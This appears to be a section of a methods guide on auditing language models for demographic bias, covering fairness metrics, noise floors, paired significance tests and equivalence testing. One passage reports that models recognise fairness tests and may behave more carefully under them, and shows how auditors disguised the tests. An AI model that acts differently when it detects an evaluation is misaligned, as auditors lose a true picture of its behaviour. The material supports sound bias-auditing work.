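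### How the form of the prompt changes the result

In simulated surveys, the way a prompt assigns the model a role can change the differences between groups. Lutz and colleagues compared nine kinds of prompt. Each prompt signalled the group with a plain label, a category and label, or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". It assigned the role with a direct instruction to be the person, a request to think of such a person, or a short interview in which the person had already answered questions about race and gender. Five open-weight models then wrote self-descriptions for 15 groups and answered survey questions for eight of them.

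To measure stereotyping, the researchers counted the words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for White or male people, such as "resilience" for Black women. In all five models, names and the interview format reduced the differences between groups in this count. When an English prompt asked OLMo 2 32B to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8% of the self-descriptions were not in English, compared with none when the prompt used the interview format.

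The survey answers changed much less. Lutz and colleagues measured how far each group's simulated answers were from real people's answers, using a scale on which random answers score 0.25. For the best model, most kinds of prompt scored about 0.14. Interviews with stated labels scored 0.12, but interviews with names did no better than the rest. Names may reduce stereotypes partly because the model does not infer the group from them, as the guesses collected by Tonneau and colleagues suggest. That would be welcome in a self-description, but it would be a problem in a survey simulation, which should reproduce real differences between groups.

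An auditor testing clinical or other judgements has to choose between asking the model for a rating, a decision or a ranking. An earlier study of charitable aid reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined 12 profiles in each field with 40 names and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four.

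The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. In triage, the average ratings for Black and White names differed by at most 0.003 points. To check that the ranking test could detect a real gap, the researchers planted gaps of known size in the triage results. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. The largest ranking penalty in the charity study was only 0.067 positions. With extra data, the researchers ruled out a penalty of that size in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

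The order of the applications had a clearer effect. On average, models ranked the first application listed 0.11 positions higher. This was about twice the largest demographic difference in the rankings, although the data were too imprecise to show that order mattered more. An auditor who always lists the White patient first could mistake this effect for racial bias, so each group should appear equally often in every position.

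Models can also detect that they are being tested, and may then behave more carefully than usual. When the four applications were identical except for names associated with different races, the models ranked them as equal every time. When asked later what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases, and in every case when that was one of the options offered. But they also gave ties every time when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they described those requests as fairness tests just as often. The models may therefore have given ties because the applications were otherwise identical, rather than to hide a preference.

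Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by giving the four applicants profiles of different quality, balanced so that every race had each level of quality equally often across the whole set. Models then described only 2% of the requests as fairness tests in their own words. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes, the figure rose to 70%, but it was 74% for similar requests with no racial contrast, so the list itself probably suggested the answer. When given a single application, the models never identified it as a fairness test on their own. Auditors who use counterfactual pairs should therefore send the two prompts in separate conversations.

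## Measuring the gap between groups

An auditor has to reduce a model's thousands of answers to a few numbers. The choice of metric matters because the same answers can show almost no gap between groups on one metric and a large gap on another.

Suppose a model simulates people deciding whether to accept a vaccine. An auditor sends it 100 counterfactual pairs, each with one profile from group A and one from group B. The model answers yes for 80 of the group A profiles and 60 of the group B profiles.

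### Differences and ratios

The simplest metric is the difference in rates:

difference = rate in group A − rate in group B = 80% − 60% = 20 percentage points

The difference ranges from −100 to 100 points. A positive difference means group A has the higher rate, and 0 means the rates are equal. If the auditor counts refusals instead, the rates are 20% and 40%, and the difference is the same size with the opposite sign. Some definitions drop the sign, so they don't show which group has the higher rate. For example, *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) defines demographic parity as an absolute difference no larger than a chosen limit.

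The difference also does not show the base rate, which is how common the outcome is overall. A gap of one percentage point hardly matters if 80% of one group and 79% of the other accept the vaccine. But if 2% of one group and 1% of the other refuse it, the same gap means that refusal is twice as common in the first group as in the second.

The disparate impact ratio (DIR) brings out gaps of this kind:

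DIR = lowest group rate / highest group rate = 60% / 80% = 0.75

The disparate impact ratio (DIR) divides the lower of two groups' rates by the higher, so it ranges from 0 to 1, and 1 means equal rates. Its main weakness is that it depends on which answer the auditor counts. In a set of 200 answers with refusal rates of 20% and 40%, the DIR is 20% / 40% = 0.50 on refusal but 60% / 80% = 0.75 on acceptance. The difference is larger when one answer is rare. With refusal rates of 1% and 2%, the DIR is still 0.50 on refusal but 98% / 99% = 0.99 on acceptance. Both figures are arithmetically correct, so an auditor could describe the same answers as very unequal or almost equal. A DIR is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports the outcome counted and the rate for each group.

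The DIR never exceeds 1, so it does not show which group has the lower rate. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing* avoids this by always dividing the minority group's rate by the majority group's, so a result above 1 means the minority group has the higher rate. The DIR is also unreliable when rates are near zero. If 1% of one group refuses and nobody in the other does, the DIR on refusal is 0, the worst possible score. If nobody in either group refuses, it is undefined.

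### The four-fifths rule

The ratio comes from US employment law. A hiring practice can be unlawful without intent to discriminate if it disproportionately excludes one group and the employer cannot show that it is related to the job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal agencies included the four-fifths rule in their *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The vaccine answers' DIR of 0.75 would be below this threshold if they were hiring decisions.

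Under the guidelines, a gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) gives the example of an employer who selects four of ten male applicants and three of ten female applicants. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.75, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. According to the same paper, courts prefer tests of statistical significance.

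*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2015) turned the rule into a formula for data sets and the algorithms trained on them, but only for two groups. Khaokaew and colleagues extended it to any number of groups by dividing the lowest group rate by the highest.

The 80% threshold is a poor guide to whether a language model's outputs are acceptable. A model can pass or fail depending on which outcome is counted. In hiring, the outcome to count is selection, because applicants want to be selected, but a vaccine survey could count either acceptance or refusal. The threshold is also far too lenient for some medical decisions. A model would pass if it sent every White patient with a heart attack to the emergency room but only 81% of Black patients with the same symptoms.

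The rule may also soon lose its official status. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. OPM, the government's personnel office, has since removed references to them from its regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The statute that makes employers liable for disparate impact would remain in force. An auditor can still calculate the ratio, but should not present 0.8 as a settled legal standard.

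### Comparing whole distributions

Many survey questions have more than two possible answers, so the rate of a single answer leaves out part of the result. Suppose half of each group says "likely", but the rest of group A says "unsure" and the rest of group B says "unlikely". Both groups have the same rate of "likely", even though the other half of their answers are completely different.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares all the answers at once. It uses entropy, written H, which measures how unpredictable an answer is. Entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 bit if two answers are equally common. If p is the share of people who give each answer, the formulas are:

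H = −Σ p log₂ p

JSD = H(all groups pooled) − average H of the separate groups

In the two-answer vaccine example, pooling the groups equally gives 70% yes and 30% no, with an entropy of 0.881 bits. The entropy is 0.722 bits for group A and 0.971 for group B, an average of 0.846. The JSD is therefore 0.881 − 0.846 = 0.035 bits. On average, one answer provides only this much of the 1 bit needed to identify the respondent's group with certainty. In the example with "unsure" and "unlikely", the JSD is 0.5 bits.

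The JSD between two groups ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1 bit, for groups with no answers in common. The maximum is higher with more groups, reaching 3 bits for eight equally weighted groups. These values assume logarithms to base 2. With natural logarithms, the vaccine example gives 0.024 instead of 0.035. Some software, including Python's SciPy library, returns the square root of the JSD, which for the vaccine example is 0.187 in base 2. A reader who doesn't know which version a study used cannot compare its JSD with another study's.

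One advantage of the JSD over the DIR is that its value doesn't depend on whether the auditor counts acceptances or refusals. It also remains finite when one group never gives an answer that the other group gives. An older measure, the Kullback divergence, can become infinite in that case. In *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, Lin (1991) claimed that avoiding this problem was one advantage of a family of measures that includes the JSD.

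| Metric | Acceptance of 80% and 60% | Acceptance of 99% and 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | 20 points | 1 point |
| DIR on acceptance | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| DIR on refusal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| JSD | 0.035 bits | 0.001 bits |

The JSD doesn't show which group is more likely to accept or which answers differ. Its values are also hard to interpret because it grows roughly with the square of the gap. Acceptance rates of 75% and 65% give a JSD of 0.009 bits, about a quarter of the value for 80% and 60%, though the gap is half as large. A JSD of 0.01 may look negligible but correspond to a gap that would matter to a health department.

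The JSD also ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in group A says "very likely" and everyone in group B says "fairly likely", the JSD is 1 bit, the same as if everyone in group B had said "very unlikely". For answers on an ordered scale, the auditor should also convert the answers to numbers and compare the averages.

### Changes within pairs

So far, the metrics have treated the two groups as separate samples. Counterfactual pairs allow a closer comparison, because each answer for group A has a matching answer for group B. Suppose the 100 pairs in the vaccine example came out like this:

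| | Group B: yes | Group B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A: yes** | 50 | 30 |
| **Group A: no** | 10 | 10 |

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the answer changes:

flip rate = pairs with different answers / all pairs = (30 + 10) / 100 = 40%

The flip rate ranges from 0 to 100%. If 30 of 100 cases change in favour of group A and 10 change in favour of group B, the flip rate is 40%, but the difference in rates is only 20 points because changes in opposite directions cancel out. With the same overall rates of 80% and 60%, the flip rate could be as low as 20%, if every change went the same way, or as high as 60%. A model that makes equally many changes in each direction can have a high flip rate and no difference in rates.

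If changing a patient's race changes a model's output equally often in each direction, whether the model is fair depends on what the auditor wants to know. A health department that uses only the totals would get the same result for both groups. But if the outputs were treatment decisions, changing the patient's race would change many patients' treatment, which is hard to defend even if the totals match. The flip rate alone does not distinguish balanced changes from a consistent preference for one group, so the auditor should report the changes in each direction, along with the noise floor.

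For ratings and other scores, the equivalent of the difference in rates is the mean paired difference:

mean paired difference = sum of (score for A − score for B) / number of pairs

The mean paired difference is in the units of the scale, so on a pain scale from 0 to 10 it can range from −10 to 10. If the auditor codes yes as 1 and no as 0, the mean paired difference in the vaccine example is (30 − 10) / 100 = 0.20, which equals the difference in rates. The mean absolute difference, which ignores the signs, is 0.40, which equals the flip rate. Reporting both averages is useful for scores too. If a model rates group A two points higher in half the pairs and two points lower in the other half, the mean paired difference is 0 but the mean absolute difference is 2.

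An average can also hide where a gap occurs. A mean paired difference of 0.2 points could come from a 0.2-point gap in every vignette, or from a two-point gap in one vignette out of ten and no gap in the other nine. The two-point gap would be more worrying because it might change a treatment decision, so the auditor should also report the result for each vignette.

### More than two groups

An audit of four races has six pairs of groups, and an audit of eight income bands has 28. To avoid reporting every pair, researchers often use the spread, which is the highest group value minus the lowest. Adding a group C with a 70% acceptance rate to the vaccine example gives a spread of 80% − 60% = 20 points. Like an absolute difference, the spread ranges from 0 to the full width of the scale and does not show which group is affected. It also leaves out every group between the two extremes.

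Researchers calculate the spread either between the groups' average scores or within each vignette and then average it, and the two methods can give very different results. Suppose three groups receive scores of 5, 6 and 7 on one vignette and 7, 6 and 5 on another. Each group averages 6, so the spread between the group averages is 0. But the spread within each vignette is 2, so the average spread is 2. The spread between averages measures consistent differences between groups, while the average spread also includes differences that cancel out across vignettes.

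In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) measured the average spread in hiring, lending and medical triage decisions when only the name on each profile changed, using six combinations of race and gender. They call this metric the "mean absolute score difference", a name inherited from earlier work, but point out that with six groups it is really a range, the highest score minus the lowest. Adding a group can widen a range but never narrow it. If the groups are equal and their scores vary only by chance, following a normal distribution, the expected range is 1.5 times as large with three groups as with two, 2.25 times as large with six, and 2.73 times as large with ten.

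In an earlier draft, the same researchers compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for a substantial disparity. Almost all of that ratio arose because six values usually have a wider spread than two, even by chance. Adding groups also tends to raise a flip rate that counts every set of prompts in which the groups do not all get the same decision, and to lower a DIR based on the lowest and highest group rates. Spreads and ratios from audits with different numbers of groups are therefore not directly comparable.

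Combining metrics into one score hides even more. Morla and colleagues calculate a combined score from the flip rate, the spread and the difference in rates, but always report the three components with it. They also do not average it across hiring, lending and triage, because a point on a hiring scale and a point on a medical urgency scale do not represent comparable harm.

### An example: simulated vaccine decisions

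The April 2025 vaccine study by Khaokaew and colleagues used both the DIR and the JSD. The researchers tested four small open-weight models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B and Galactica 6.7B. They also tried GPT-3.5 but could not afford to test it in full. These models are now old, so the study is more useful as an example of method than as evidence about current systems.

The categories in the profiles came from the Understanding America Study: two genders, three races, eight income bands, three levels of education and four levels of worry, along with age. The researchers call the profiles "digital twins" of survey respondents in the abstract, but in the appendix they describe choosing representative values for each attribute. Without age, the categories can be combined into 576 profiles. With five ages and the study's four phases of 2020, that would make 11,520 prompts, very close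 to the reported 11,500 answers per model, so the researchers probably used every combination of attributes rather than copying real people's profiles. If so, income could not explain the racial gaps in the models' answers, but it could still explain part of the gaps in the survey, and the two sets of gaps would not be strictly comparable.

Every prompt also described a country with unequal access to healthcare and differing levels of trust in government and medical institutions. This description was the same for every group, but it may have led the models to link race or income with refusal. The question was how likely the person was to get vaccinated, but the model had to answer yes or no, so a reluctant yes counted the same as an enthusiastic one. Taking the majority of three answers removed more of the variation.

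The researchers first compared the overall refusal rates in the models' answers with those in the survey. In early 2020, about 25% of real respondents said they would refuse. The share was more than 40% in the summer and slightly under 40% at the end of the year. Llama 3 was closest to the survey in the first half of the year, Gemma 2 in the summer and Ministral in the last months, but no model was close throughout the year.

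They then compared groups within each model's answers. The results for race and income were:

| | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | Ministral | Galactica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race: DIR | 0.942 | 0.602 | 0.864 | 0.973 |
| Race: JSD | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.0000 |
| Income: DIR | 0.624 | 0.236 | 0.404 | 0.889 |
| Income: JSD | 0.019 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.0001 |

Gemma 2 has the largest income gap on both metrics. Its DIR of 0.236 means the rate in one income band was less than a quarter of the rate in another. All four models have a lower DIR for income than for race, but this comparison is not quite fair because the income ratio uses the extremes of eight bands, while the race ratio uses the extremes of only three groups.

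Ministral has a larger income gap than Llama 3 when measured by the DIR, but a smaller one when measured by the JSD. Different base rates could explain this. For example, if acceptance ranged from 56% to 90% in one model and from 16% to 40% in another, the first model would have the larger gap in percentage points but the second would have the lower DIR. Llama 3 predicted fewer refusals than Ministral, which fits this explanation, but the table does not include the rates needed to confirm it.

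It is also unclear which answer the DIR counts. Khaokaew and colleagues define the DIR using the probability of vaccine acceptance, but later define acceptance as the percentage who answered that they would not get vaccinated. By that definition, their statement that Black respondents in the survey had higher acceptance means that they refused more often, the opposite of what most readers would assume. Counting refusals instead of agreements to get vaccinated could completely change the DIR results.

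Gemma 2's results for race suggest that "acceptance" in the table has its ordinary meaning. The model predicted refusal for over 70% of Black profiles, the highest rate of any race. If its DIR of 0.602 compared refusal rates, the lowest rate for any race would be at least 42%. With three equally weighted groups, the JSD would then be at least 0.027 in natural logarithms, and higher in bits, but the table gives 0.009. If the DIR compared acceptance rates, acceptance of 25% for Black profiles and 42% for the highest group could give a much closer JSD of about 0.010. This is only an inference, since the researchers do not report each group's acceptance rate, give the base of the logarithm, or explain how they combined more than two groups.

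Galactica looks the fairest, but it may have ignored the profiles. Its results are also nearly even across gender and education, which makes this more plausible. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing answers across levels of worry, which should make some difference. If the answers barely changed, the even results would show only that the model was not using the profiles.

Llama 3's DIR of 0.942 for race may also make the model look fairer than it is, because the model predicted few refusals for any race and the DIR on acceptance is always close to 1 when nearly everyone accepts.

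The researchers' conclusions are hard to reconcile. They write in the results that most models obscure disparities rather than amplify them, but in the conclusion they write that some models amplify disparities by race, income or education. Both could be true if the models understated racial gaps and overstated the others. But the researchers break down the survey's results only by race, and even Gemma 2, which had the largest racial gap of the four models, showed less contrast than the survey. Their claim that models amplify gaps by income or education may be right, but readers cannot confirm it without the survey's rates for those groups. The researchers also write that Llama 3 and Galactica capture the effects of race and income quite well, even though Galactica gave nearly the same answers for every group.

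### Choosing a metric

The best metric depends on the type of output, but auditors should always publish the rate or average for each group. Readers can then calculate the difference, the spread and the disparate impact ratio for whichever outcome they consider important. To calculate the flip rate, readers also need the paired answers, and for the Jensen-Shannon divergence they need the share of each group that gave each answer.

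| Output | Suitable metric | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no survey answers | Difference in rates | Which group has the higher rate |
| A rare outcome, such as refusal by 1–2% of people | DIR on the rare outcome, with the difference in rates | The number of times the outcome occurred in each group |
| Survey answers with several unordered options | JSD | The base of the logarithm |
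| Survey answers on an ordered scale | Difference in average scores, with the JSD | The numbers assigned to the answers |
| Yes-or-no decisions on counterfactual pairs | Flip rate, with the difference in rates | The changes in each direction and the noise floor |
| Ratings of counterfactual pairs | Mean paired difference | The average size of the differences without their signs, and the result for each vignette |
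| Ratings of three or more groups | Spread between group averages | The number of groups and which are highest and lowest |
| Generated text | Mean paired difference in a text score, such as reading ease | How the researchers calculated the score |

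## Telling a real gap from chance variation

A model that treats two groups identically will still give them slightly different results, because its answers vary from run to run. An auditor therefore has to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce before interpreting the gap the audit found.

### Measuring the noise floor

To measure the noise floor, the auditor sends the same prompt several times and calculates the share of pairs of runs whose answers differ. Ten runs of one prompt make 45 pairs. If the model answers yes seven times and no three times, 7 × 3 = 21 of those pairs disagree, so the floor for that prompt is 21/45, or 47%. If all ten answers agree, the floor is 0. The auditor repeats this for each prompt and averages the results.

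In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often an agent's decisions changed when it was given the same case again. The agent, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, took 16 invented patients from triage through to documentation, and the researchers scored six yes-or-no decisions for each. They ran each vignette ten times and compared every pair of runs. The decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons (374 of 4,320), which is the instability floor. The floor was 2.2% for escalating to intensive care and 17.9% for flagging caution about a controlled drug. The prompt gave no criteria for flagging caution, so some of that instability may come from a vague question. In 75 of the 96 combinations of vignette and decision, the agent did the same thing all ten times, so all the disagreement came from the other 21.

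One model's floor is a poor predictor of another's. Across the first model and five others tested on the same vignettes, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range.

A small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows what can go wrong without a floor. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, which looks like bias. But running the original description a second time changed 5 of 24. (The researchers had also reworded some of the original prompts after the model declined to answer them, so the numbers are only an illustration.) They recommend a procedure with four steps:

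1. Run every version of the prompt several times on the same cases, mixing the versions in random order and changing nothing between repeats.
2. Report the flip rate separately for each decision, because an overall average may describe none of them.
3. Report each flip rate beside the noise floors of both groups, and test for a consistent direction with a signed paired test.
4. State the model's settings, and use the same settings as the system that patients or researchers will use.

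Auditing at temperature 0 to remove noise can exaggerate small differences between groups, so the last step rules it out unless the real system also runs at 0.

### Why flip rates hide real effects

The obvious way to use the floor is to check whether the flip rate exceeds it. Unfortunately, this is a weak test. Suppose the model answers yes with probability p for group A and q for group B, and that the answers are independent. The two answers in a pair differ if the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse:

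flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two answers for group A differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two answers for group B with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these two floors is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting it from the flip rate leaves:

flip rate − average floor = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

With rates of 50% and 60%, the flip rate is 50%. The floors are 50% and 48%, which average 49%, so the ten-point gap adds one point to the flip rate. A five-point gap would add a quarter of a point, which is too little for any audit of ordinary size to detect.

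If the auditor measures the floor for only one group, the flip rate can fall below it even when there is a real gap. For example, if the two groups' rates are 60% and 70%, the flip rate is 46%, but the first group's floor is 48%. A flip rate within the floor is therefore no evidence that a model is fair.

A signed paired test does better because it uses the direction of each change. For yes-or-no answers, the usual choice is the exact McNemar test, which uses only the pairs whose answers differ and checks whether they split evenly. In the earlier vaccine example, 30 of 100 pairs changed in favour of group A and 10 in favour of group B. If the group made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically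 significant if it is below 5%.

Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated a model that was ten percentage points more likely to answer yes for one group on every vignette, and sampled one answer per group for each vignette. The gap raised the flip rate by less than one percentage point. The McNemar test detected the gap in 15% of simulations with 50 vignettes, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. But when the gap favoured one group on half the vignettes and the other group on the rest, the test gave a significant result only 5% of the time, even with 300 vignettes. To find effects that cancel out like this, an auditor needs repeated answers for both groups on each vignette.

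### Comparing many groups

Chance alone produces a larger gap between the highest and lowest rates when an audit compares more groups. Suppose a model answers yes 50% of the time for every group, and the auditor collects 100 answers from each. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The expected gap is the standard error multiplied by a constant, which is 1.128 for two groups and 2.847 for eight. That gives an expected gap of 5.6 points with two groups and 14.2 points with eight.

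With eight groups, the lowest and highest rates will typically be near 43% and 57%. The disparate impact ratio (DIR) is then about 0.75, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, so a model with no true disparity fails the rule.

| Groups | Expected gap with 100 answers each | Typical DIR | Expected gap with 1,000 answers each | Typical DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points | 0.89 | 1.8 points | 0.96 |
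| 4 | 10.3 points | 0.81 | 3.3 points | 0.94 |
| 6 | 12.7 points | 0.78 | 4.0 points | 0.92 |
| 8 | 14.2 points | 0.75 | 4.5 points | 0.91 |

The same calculation can be applied to the vaccine study by Khaokaew and colleagues, which had about 1,440 answers per income band. Chance alone would give a DIR of roughly 0.93 if 50% of profiles accepted the vaccine, or 0.86 if 20% did. The income DIRs for Gemma 2, Ministral and Llama 3 are all below 0.63, which is far too low to be due to chance, but Galactica's 0.889 may well be due to chance.

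AgentFairBench corrects for the number of groups. Morla and colleagues now compare the spread across six groups with the spread that six identical groups would show, rather than with the difference between two runs. To estimate the spread for identical groups, they run each prompt two or three times and record how far each score falls from the average of its repeats. They then draw six of these deviations at random, scale them to the amount of noise on each profile, and calculate their spread. If the observed spread divided by this simulated one is clearly above 1, the groups differ by more than noise. A rougher shortcut for six groups is to divide the uncorrected ratio by 2.25, which reduces the 2.4 in their early draft to about 1.07.

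Of the 40 combinations of model, field and type of prompt, 32 had a ratio above 1 before the correction, and 10 had a ratio above 1 after it. Most of those 10 came from a model that gave nearly identical outputs each time, so the noise in the denominator was close to zero and the ratio was unreliable.

Morla and colleagues also test whether the groups come out in a consistent order. They shuffle the group labels among the six scores for each profile, recalculate each group's average, and repeat this 10,000 times to see how often the averages spread as widely as in the real data. The results can differ from those of the corrected ratio. In two combinations, the spread was wider than the noise, but no group was consistently higher or lower. In four others, all in hiring, the spread was no wider than the noise, but the order was too consistent to be chance. White men's names had the lowest average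 in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The shuffling test shows only that the labels matter, not which group differs from the others.

### What majority voting does

Some researchers run each prompt several times and keep the majority answer, as Khaokaew and colleagues did. Voting reduces the noise, but it also changes the gap. If the model answers yes with probability p, the majority of three independent runs is yes with probability:

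p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Rates of 60% and 70% become about 65% and 78%, so a gap of 10 points grows to nearly 14. Near the ends of the scale, the gap shrinks. Rates of 5% and 10% become 0.7% and 2.8%, which reduces the gap from 5 points to about 2. The DIR on the same answers falls from 0.50 to 0.26, so the disparity looks worse by the DIR even though the gap in points is smaller.

Majority voting reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. When Bellibatlu and colleagues took the majority of five runs, the noise floor fell from 8.7% to 5.3%. Voting quickly gives a consistent result when the model makes a decision one way 90% of the time, but it hardly helps when the decision is close to evenly split. Voting makes sense only if the system under audit also votes. Otherwise, it is better to keep every answer and report the share that are yes, which averages out the noise without distorting the rates.

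### The case as the unit of analysis

An audit that runs each of six vignettes five times has 30 pairs of answers for every comparison, but those pairs are not independent. If something in one vignette, such as a migraine case, leads the model to rate one group's pain lower, all five runs of that vignette will show it. More runs give a more precise estimate of how the model treats these six patients, but not of how it would treat others.

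The remedy is to average the differences within each case and then test across cases. In the larger of their two studies, Young and Matthews do this with a sign-flip test. If the patient's identity makes no difference, each case's average difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test goes through the possible combinations of signs and counts how many give an overall average at least as far from zero as the real one. Six cases have only 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so even if all six differences point the same way, the two-sided p-value cannot go below 2/64, or 3.1%. That is too high to remain significant after correcting for seven comparisons, so the study relies mainly on the 50 cases from Q-Pain.

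Measuring the noise floor also requires enough cases. An earlier measurement by Bellibatlu and colleagues used only four vignettes and gave a floor of 13.6% instead of 8.7%, and two of the six decisions appeared never to change.

### Pairing on seeds

Using the same seed for both prompts in a pair can remove much of the noise within a case. Suppose the software answers yes whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the model's probability of yes. If that probability is 50% for one prompt and 60% for the other, a shared number gives different answers only when it falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens 10% of the time. Separate numbers give different answers 50% of the time. The average gap is ten percentage points either way, but with shared numbers the auditor needs less than a fifth as many pairs to measure it with the same precision.

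*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), which uses shared seeds to compare different models, points out that sharing seeds changes how the outputs pair up but not how likely each output is. The pairing affects the flip rate, so the flip rate of same-seed pairs isn't comparable with a noise floor measured across different seeds. The (p − q)² formula doesn't apply to same-seed pairs either, because it assumes independent answers. Young and Matthews therefore calculate a second flip rate from pairs with different seeds and compare that one with the floor.

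Pairing fails if the provider ignores the seed or does not accept one, as with the service Young and Matthews used to reach Claude Haiku 4.5. They also found no benefit from pairing for models that reasoned at length before answering, probably because the two texts soon diverge and the same random numbers then apply to different words. An auditor can check whether pairing works by comparing the two flip rates, since the same-seed rate should be clearly lower if it does.

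Shared seeds can also cause problems if every case uses the same one. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had models answer multiple-choice tests many times. When all the questions in one pass shared a seed, the model tended to get certain groups of questions right or wrong together, because a random number that favoured the letter B did so in every question. The twelve sets of runs in which each answer had its own seed showed no such pattern. Seeds should therefore match across the groups within a case but differ between cases. The pain audit reused the same few seeds for every case, so the random variation in its results may be partly correlated across cases.

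### Correcting for many comparisons

If an audit compares seven groups with a reference group, and each test is independent and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. At the same 5% rate, an audit the size of Young and Matthews's, which made 1,386 comparisons, would have about 69 significant results by chance alone.

The Holm procedure limits the probability of even one false alarm to 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results that the auditor reports as real. Its threshold for each p-value is 5% times the p-value's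 rank, divided by the number of tests. The auditor finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and reports that result as real, along with every result that has a smaller p-value.

Suppose that four of seven comparisons have p-values below 5%:

| p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| 0.008 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 |
| 0.020 | 0.0100 | 0.0214 |
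| 0.045 | 0.0125 | 0.0286 |

Two results remain significant after the Holm correction, and three after Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm is the better choice if wrongly reporting even one gap would do serious harm. Benjamini–Hochberg suits broad screening where someone will follow up each result.

Both procedures depend on which tests the auditor counts together. The four hiring results in AgentFairBench remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction over 34 tests. Morla and colleagues would have reported six under the original wording of their plan, but that wording counted some of the same data twice. A stricter version of the correction, which allows for any relationship between the tests, left three. Morla and colleagues disclose all three counts, which is good practice. An auditor does better still by publishing the list of comparisons before collecting any answers and keeping to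 it.

### No difference detected, and a difference shown to be negligible

An audit that finds nothing may simply have been too small. The minimum detectable difference shows how small. It is the gap that the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level:

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × standard error

The minimum detectable difference is 2.80 times the standard error. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose an audit has 25 cases, and the average difference in pain rating varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The standard error is 0.5/√25 = 0.1, so the minimum detectable difference is 0.28 points. Reducing that to 0.14 points would take 100 cases.

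Before they begin, auditors should calculate how likely their test is to detect a gap of a given size. Morla and colleagues estimate that their test would detect a shift of half the run-to-run standard deviation 97% of the time with either 50 profiles run twice or 36 profiles run three times. The two designs need almost the same number of runs, and they recommend the second because the third run gives a better estimate of the run-to-run variation.

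Failing to detect a gap does not show that it is negligible, even in a well-planned audit. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines whether shrinking a model changes its answers, points out that a small enough test will detect nothing. To show that a gap is negligible, the auditor needs an equivalence test. Before anyone sees the results, the auditor chooses a margin, the largest gap that would not matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the gap is reliably below the margin's upper limit and above its lower one. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval, the range of gaps compatible with the data, lies within the margin.

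With a margin of 5 percentage points in either direction, four outcomes are possible:

| Estimated gap | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −2 to 4 | No difference detected, and any difference is negligible |
| 1 point | −14 to 16 | No difference detected, but a large one is possible |
| 2 points | 1 to 3 | A real but negligible difference |
| 12 points | 8 to 16 | A real difference that is large enough to matter |

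The first two rows have the same estimate, and reporting both only as "not significant" would hide that the second audit was almost entirely inconclusive. Young and Matthews could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions on their six original cases, so they describe the result as no detected difference rather than as proof that none exists.

In one audit, Vohra and Ravikiran used the charity study's largest penalty, 0.067 positions, as their margin for rankings. In hiring, any penalty for Black names was smaller than 0.052 positions, which is within the margin. The upper limits were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so they could not rule out penalties larger than the margin in those two settings.

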